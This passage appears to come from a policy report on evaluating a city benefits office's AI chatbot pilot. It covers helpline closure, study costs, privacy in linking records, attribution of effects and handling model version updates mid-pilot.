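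The pilot kept the helpline open for everyone, so it could not have shown the effects of closing it. If the results are good, the city may close the helpline after launch to save money, and people who have no internet access or struggle to write will lose their main source of help. The city could learn more by closing the helpline in a few districts first and comparing unclaimed benefits there with those elsewhere, while keeping a way to reopen it.

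Even with good results at all three stages, the office would not know whether the developer had permission to use its training text, whether it trained on earlier claimants' conversations, or who ranked the model's answers about benefits and how much those workers were paid. As a buyer, the office can require access to the relevant records and workers in the contract.

### What makes these studies difficult

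Model tests, such as the AI Security Institute's simulated company network, are expensive to build but often cheap to repeat. A field study costs nearly as much the second time because researchers need new participants. If following up each person costs $50, the smaller version of the benefits pilot costs $230,000, excluding staff. The office can reduce this cost by using its own payment records instead of interviews, but the records won't show why people gave up.

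Weidinger and colleagues describe the Collingridge dilemma, in which early evaluation has the most influence on a technology but later evaluation is more accurate. By the time the benefits office has good evidence, it may have retrained its staff and ended its helpline contract. Launching in stages helps if the city is willing to stop.

**Usage data and privacy.** The supplier may hold the conversations while the office holds the payments, so neither alone can tell whether bad advice cost someone money. Linking the two records would show this, but it would also create a file of people's debts, illnesses and family troubles. The office could link them itself, delete names afterwards and publish only totals. Even then, breaking down results by group can expose people in small groups. Weidinger and colleagues warn that collecting data on sensitive traits to check for fairness can put communities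 at risk, and that some may experience inclusion in a study as surveillance.

**Attribution.** The pilot measures the effect of offering the whole service, not just the model. To learn how much the model contributes, the office would have to randomly assign people to two versions that differ only in the model. People in the helpline group may also use a general chatbot on their phones. If 30% of them do and gain as much as they would from the office's chatbot, the pilot will measure a true benefit of four points as only 2.8. After launch there is no random comparison group, and a change in the benefit rules could easily affect outcomes much more than the chatbot does.

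A model may be replaced while a pilot is under way. A six-month pilot that began with Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, for example, would still have been running when Anthropic released version 5.2. The office could keep one version throughout, which would give a cleaner result about a model that is out of date by the end. It could instead accept updates, but the Ada Lovelace Institute cautions that even small changes can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably.

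For a public service, it usually makes more sense to accept updates and study the service as people will experience it. The office can record which version handled each conversation, rerun the advisers' 600 cases before every update, and reject an update that wrongly turns away more eligible people. The pilot's findings about people will probably stay accurate for longer than its findings about the model. If 60% of claimants never open the chatbot, a more accurate version alone is unlikely to help them.
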